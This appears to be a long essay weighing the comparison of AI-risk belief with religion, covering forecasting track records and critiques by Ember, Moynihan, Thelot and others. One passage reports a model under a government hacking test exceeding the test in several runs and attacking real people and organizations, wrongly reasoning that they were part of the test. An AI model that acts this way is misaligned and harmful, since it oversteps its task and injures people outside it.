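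This progress surprised the journalist Dylan Matthews, among others. After attending an EA conference in 2015, he wrote in Vox that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement able to do great good for poor people and animals. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions are poor at prediction or not very interested in it. He also trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI a decade ago "much, much more", though he calls this a blunt heuristic.

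Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, so Briggs could fairly count him as an insider. That matters if you are relying on Matthews's change of mind, but much less if you are looking at the revenue and test scores yourself. Matthews's examples of people whose bets paid off have the same weakness as Jackson's three warnings, which is that they were chosen after the fact.

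The believers also helped to build what they predicted. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points out that two early EAs, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, co-invented the training method that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. A small group of EAs also worked out early how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Perhaps others would have done all this anyway, as henryaj concedes. If not, the arrival of powerful AI is still real, but it is weaker evidence of the community's foresight, just as a fire is weaker evidence of foresight if the person who predicted it also started it.

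### Part two: catastrophe if we are unprepared

Commenters on Matthews's essay quickly separated AI's progress from its risk. One had thought AI was a "nothingburger" but now believed that the AI safety community had, if anything, underestimated its progress. The commenter said that whether the community had done much about the risk was a different debate. Whether the community was right about the size of the risk is also a separate question.

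A good record of forecasting progress doesn't settle whether believers' judgement should move an outsider. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on its 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI, it found correlations close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record has a similar gap. In 2021 he wrote a story about the world up to 2026, and Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him. He had foreseen popular chatbots, huge training budgets and teams of AI agents that check one another's work, and he got several of the dates nearly right. He had also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological camps, and he agreed that this prediction was basically a miss. *Futurism's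 Track Record* describes this as a common pattern, in which futurists tend to be fairly good at judging what will be technically feasible but show little ability to foresee its long-term social consequences, and human extinction would be such a consequence.

No AI has caused anything like the catastrophe in the story, but people can now watch capable systems misbehave. In 2022 they mostly had to argue about whether this would happen. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual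 safeguards against hacking were off.

In one case the model tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently.

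This is strong evidence against the idea that capable systems will do what their makers intend. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because we would see incidents like this both in a world heading for catastrophe and in one where AI is dangerous but manageable. For the second step, from misbehaviour to catastrophe, a factor of 2 or 3 seems easier to defend than 20. Still, it is the right kind of evidence, because the sceptics in the 2023 experiment had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities and harmful power-seeking would persuade them and that theoretical arguments wouldn't. Attacking strangers to finish a task is some way short of seeking power, so an outsider can reasonably move a little now and wait to see whether power-seeking appears.

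### Part three: great good if we are prepared

The believers' own record on the promise of heaven is discouraging. Matthews himself cites the Extropians, a group of technological optimists in the 1990s, as a case of speculation going badly wrong. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) reviews forecasts that seven of them made in 1995 about things like unlimited lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. The least accurate forecaster was Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who expected people to be reviving the frozen dead and uploading minds to computers by 2026.

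Prominent Extropians included Yudkowsky, Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the group's archived discussions from 1996 cover much of today's debate about AI. Anyone who follows Matthews in trusting the community that predicted transformative AI therefore has to count these forecasts in its record too.

Futurists' general track record is disputed. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and found most of them poor at prediction, while *The track record of futurists seems fine* argues the opposite. The Extropian forecasts at least show that people can anticipate AI early and still be very wrong in predicting paradise.

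AI has done useful things since 2022, as the billions people pay for it show, but it has not come close to ending disease and poverty. That promise also depends on our having prepared, and hardly anyone in the field thinks we have, so the fact that it hasn't come true yet is only weak evidence against it. Briggs's low weight is easiest to defend here, because there is still almost no evidence to weigh against the record of failed promises.

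### Acting on a small chance

One commenter pointed out that you could give Briggs's view significant credence and still think AI risk was worth working on, because so few people were working on it and a takeover would be so bad. The commenter added that something about this defence felt "sleazy and motivated", although it was hard to see where it went wrong.

Part of the unease is probably that the man in the story can use this defence so easily, since he can always raise the stakes by promising a bigger heaven or a worse hell. The defence is much better when the probability is based on something other than the stakes. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment settled on 0.12% after long study, and many found their estimates worryingly high.

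Even then, the value of the work depends on how much it reduces the danger, not just on how large the danger is. Commenters under Matthews's essay were still arguing about the size of that reduction in 2026. Another commenter thought the defence could justify a donation or an engineering job, but found it hard to imagine anyone doing really good research on a problem they didn't believe existed.

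## The post among other comparisons of AI belief with religion

Many other writers have compared belief in AI doom, or AI salvation, with religion. They mostly notice the same features that Briggs did, but they draw different conclusions. Some infer that doom is unlikely. Others use the comparison to explain where the belief came from, to criticise how believers live, or to ask who profits from it. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

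### From failed predictions to improbability

Briggs reasoned that claims of this form have always failed and so deserve almost no weight. Later in 2022, a student of philosophy and religion who posts as Ember published a version of the argument on the EA Forum that allowed for exceptions. Ember agreed that predictions of the end of the world have a terrible record as a group, but argued that people making a new one could still earn trust by showing how it differed from the others and why that made it more credible.

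Ember thought climate scientists could do this. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and 10 got the rate about right. Ember thought evangelicals who expect the end times couldn't, because they argue from scripture, and grouped AI researchers with them because the field had been promising too much for decades. James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research found that most of the researchers were disappointed with 25 years of results, and Japan's government spent $850 million on a "Fifth Generation" project that ended in 1992 short of its goals. Ember therefore rejected the estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, who gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change about 0.1%.

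A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that Ember was treating the two fields unequally. Many of climate science's intermediate predictions had come true, but so had many predictions about the speed of AI progress, and neither field's apocalypse had happened. Ember answered that longer hurricane seasons and melting glaciers already looked apocalyptic. Another commenter pointed out that most climate scientists don't predict human extinction, so Ember was comparing the ordinary forecasts of one field with the most extreme forecasts of the other.

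The old disappointments in AI also have little bearing on what powerful AI would do to us. The researchers Lighthill reviewed had promised machines that worked, and their record counts against predictions that powerful AI will arrive soon, or did before the progress of the last few years.

Another commenter asked about the greenhouse effect, which a scientist first proposed in 1824, long before anyone measured a rise in temperatures. That scientist presumably wasn't closer to a prophet, but he had no record of successful forecasts to show Ember. A new warning has to rely on theory and experiment at first, and Ember's test needs to allow for that.

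Ember was 95% sure that AI predictions parallel religious ones, but unsure how much the parallel should lower the credibility of the AI predictions.

### From where the belief came from

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in 2008 that the plot of popular books about robotics and AI came from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the ancient texts, God ends history, makes a new world and resurrects people in glorified bodies. In books by futurists like Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, people upload their minds into machines and enjoy a virtual paradise, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees that this will happen. AI safety researchers offer no such guarantee, so the comparison fits them less well than the futurists.

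The anthropologist Beth Singler studied transhumanists, who hope to end suffering and death through technology, by attending a two-day conference of about 60 of them in Britain. When she suggested that their search for the ultimate basis of "the good" sounded like talk about a deity, they strongly denied it.

She also studied LessWrong, where in 2010 a member proposed "Roko's basilisk", a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Some members said they had heard the same idea in Sunday school. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had psychologically damaged some readers. In the site's 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without any, so many members could have learned religious stories at home.

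Singler thinks that people who ask only whether an apocalypse arrived on time miss its moral commentary on what is wrong with the world now and what we should do. She doesn't conclude that the forecasts are false. Her conference coincided with the 2016 match in which the AI system AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and one speaker was pleased to have won a bet on when a machine would do this. His forecast was checkable and correct, whatever influence religion had on his thinking.

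In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan finds Christian patterns on both sides of the AI debate. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and safety advocates want to slow it or make it safe, but both expect a threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may disappear. Moynihan finds the same split among Christians who thought that spiritual perfection would end human life as we know it. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly, while the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit threw off moral restraint to become godlike sooner. Medieval theologians also distinguished what God does from the far wider range of what he could do, and Moynihan likens this to the difference between an aligned superintelligence and an unaligned one.

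Moynihan still distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. He says they differ in who is in control, God or us, and in what happens to morality. A religious apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends it and leaves nobody in the universe to care. He calls the risks from AI "very real" and says he isn't trying to undermine work on AI safety.

A belief's origin can't make it false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but in the 1960s the discovery of radiation left over from the early universe convinced almost all of them that he had been broadly right.

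A belief's origin matters only if you are relying on the believer's word. If the origin is suspect, you lose a reason to believe the claim, but you don't gain a reason to think it is wrong.

The German philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg had this argument about the idea of progress, and Moynihan sides with Blumenberg. In 1949 Löwith called the idea illegitimate because it was Christian belief about the end times in secular form. In 1964 Blumenberg replied that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, which left them free to see history as their own work. But Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer to where history was going, and they stretched the idea of progress to provide one. Moynihan suspects that people are now stretching the idea of existential risk in the same way. He most distrusts the hope that an aligned AGI will give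 a final, perfect answer to all our problems, because people who believe this may want to lock the answer in without debate.

Used like this, a genealogical critique can help people decide where to look for mistakes. Jackson did much the same under Briggs's post. He suggested that AI might be a real danger that people were forcing into a Christian-influenced story about a messiah. If so, he thought, they should be slower to imagine the danger as a person and should think more about economic and technological trends. He thought a story in which many AI systems gradually transform the economy might be underrated because it was complicated and unfamiliar.

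A commenter with a Chinese upbringing had a more basic objection, that the post had never made sense to them. They asked whether Briggs had close friends from non-Abrahamic cultures (those outside the Jewish, Christian and Islamic traditions), because he seemed to assume that something like religion was close to universal. Briggs said that he did, but had not when he was young, and that he was "pretty steeped" in Abrahamic influences. He denied that the post assumed anything about universal religious experience.

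He then said he would now write the post a little differently and try harder to separate two ideas. He was "as convinced as ever" that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong. But the number of people making them might only show that, in cultures influenced by Abrahamic religion, this is how people express large hopes and fears. He didn't think doubting those claims justified complacency about AI.

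This concedes quite a lot. If people would describe any very powerful technology in messianic terms, the long record of failed messiahs counts against their description but is a poor guide to the technology. Similarly, if a village blames every fever on demons, it has been wrong about demons every time, but it would be foolish to conclude that nobody there is ill. Briggs can still doubt the prophecy, but that no longer gives him much reason to think the danger is low.

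### From how the believers live

Briggs's list of religious traits in EA included pledges, tithing, special diets, mass gatherings and key texts. The movement's best-known pledge does resemble tithing, since it commits people to giving away at least a tenth of their income until they retire or die.

One commenter replied that all community organisations have gatherings, and that you would need to look at environmentalism and political parties to see what was normal. That seems right, because without such a baseline the list may describe any group that cares a lot about something. Another commenter said that the people most interested in alignment seemed to be the least interested in tithing and special diets. If so, that weakens Briggs's suggestion that a religious sort of community had naturally produced a messiah, since we would then expect the most observant members to be the most interested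 in alignment.

Richard, who had raised the climate parallel, said that EA encourages debate while religions tend to demand blind faith. A commenter answered that most early believers in AI safety had probably weighed the arguments, but that as the idea spread, people would adopt it because of money, conformity and the authority of leaders. Another commenter thought this stretched the word "religious" too far, because most people also take it on trust that the Earth orbits the Sun. It does stretch the word, but deference is still a concern even if it isn't religious.

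The comparison was more useful when people asked what EA could learn from religion, which was closer to Briggs's own interest. One commenter pointed out that Christians have to help the poor even if the Second Coming is tomorrow. Effective altruists who wrongly became convinced that AGI was close might decide that ordinary charity was pointless. A commenter on Ember's paper worried about brilliant 23-year-olds who were looking to the movement for meaning and heading for burnout. Both concerns are good reasons to pay attention to how the community lives, whether or not AI is dangerous.

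Others have been much harsher. The literary scholar William Benzon called belief in AI doom a millennial cult. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, writes about Yudkowsky and the "rationalist" community around LessWrong under headings like "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". He accuses the community of incubating salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science, and says this matters now that its former members are asking the public to trust them on AI. Conduct like that would be a good reason not to take a group's word for things, but it is much less relevant to claims that outsiders can check.

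The targets of such criticism often take it as an insult. In September 2026 Scott Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid, and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, denied making personal attacks. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. The distinction is a good one, and the word "cult" attacks people rather than their ideas.

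In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) dealt with the arguments before calling Pinker's public writing dishonourable. He wrote that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has given a compelling reason why this should stop just below the human level. Readers can judge that argument without knowing how Alexander lives. By itself, though, it supports only the arrival of very capable AI, not the catastrophe.

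### From whom the warnings serve

Adam Becker, a science writer, argued in The Atlantic that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy us serve the same interests as those who predict it will solve all our problems. Discussing Becker's article in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, the religion scholar Russell Johnson suggests that both predictions make AI seem powerful and inevitable, and therefore worth investing in. His best example is a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways before viewers learn that they are watching an advertisement for Alexa+. He compares this with believers who find talk of the end times reassuring because it reminds them of God's power, and they believe they are on God's side.

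Some doomers share the optimists' picture of what AI could do. Farrell (2025) notes in a review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, that Becker's book on Silicon Valley opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky also told the journalist Sigal Samuel that he still wants superintelligence eventually, so that humanity can settle another solar system before the Sun dies. Samuel's article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025) examines Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence now, and would have governments bomb data centres if necessary, which would be an odd position for people trying to sell AI.

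Johnson likens such authors to Jonah, whose prophecy of destruction only made people more devoted. Jonah is an awkward example for this argument because, in the Bible, the people of Nineveh believe him and change their ways, and God spares the city. His warning worked, but it would still be counted as a failed prophecy.

The charge of salesmanship became more common in 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when AI insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that talk of a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich.

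Some executives plausibly gain from sounding frightened. That is probably a good reason to seek a second opinion, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false, just as a locksmith's profits don't show that burglars aren't real. The complaint about distraction is stronger because it doesn't require the warnings to be false or insincere. Even if AI might kill everyone in ten years, people living next to a data centre have a problem now. But to show that one concern crowds out the other, critics would need evidence about where attention and money go.

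Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Wennerberg (2026) quotes him in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* and believes he is sincere, unlike the technology critic Paris Marx, who regards the apocalypse as a science-fiction storyline that makes AI products look more capable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that only the correctness of such a claim matters. That is the right place to start for anyone who can examine the case, but it is too strict for readers who can't settle the question themselves and have to decide whom to believe.

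Samuel is more even-handed than her title, which sounds like another accusation of salesmanship. She found many of the doomers' arguments "alarmingly compelling", then read the people who think AI is a normal technology and found them compelling too. Her view shifted, as it does with the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. She concluded that each side had a worldview, a set of assumptions, methods, evidence and values that support one another, and that readers should examine the parts of both. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the label. As oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, their essay on AI as normal technology has the stated aim of presenting "a worldview rather than defending a proposition". Both sides therefore have worldviews, so having one can't be what makes the doomers wrong.

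Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) makes the bolder inference that AI warnings, because they follow the pattern of millenarian stories, matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot finds six steps in most of these stories: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and a utopia. He matches each step with something in the AI story, where the rescuer is the researcher who solves alignment.

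Briggs's example of a secular rescue, in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, counts against his argument. Asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth, and a government that ignored one because the story was too familiar would be making a terrible mistake. The match between AI-risk arguments and prophecy is also looser than it looks. In the Book of Revelation, paradise follows the catastrophe, but in the case for alignment research, as in the speech Briggs wrote for his imaginary prophet, the two are alternatives, and the point of preparing is to reach paradise without the catastrophe.

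Thelot is more persuasive when he asks who would be saved. The people imagining the AI utopia are mostly rich Western men, and he doubts that they would share it any better than people share the Earth's resources now. Such unequal sharing would be a serious problem even if every promise about AI came true.

Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, applies the comparison to the optimists. When Elon Musk predicted that money wouldn't matter in 2036, Kahn first took it as an economic forecast, then decided it was a religious vision from a great salesman. The prediction may be both, but it has a date, so anyone will be able to check it then.

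### How Briggs differs

Briggs wrote as a member of the movement, for other members, while most of the harsher critics were warning the public about it. He accused no one of lying or of running a cult. His argument concerns only how likely the claim is to be true, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone has made money from AI.

That makes Briggs's argument easier to answer. Someone who thinks he has the probability wrong can show him evidence. Hubinger can do little to dispel the suspicion that he is selling something, because a good salesman would also claim to be sincere.

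Briggs also hoped that people who worry about AI would realise how they sound to others, and they may still need to. At a talk by Marx in 2026, Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg partly blamed the way researchers talk, and complained that Hubinger had mentioned the possible death of everyone on Earth as if it were a fun little fact.
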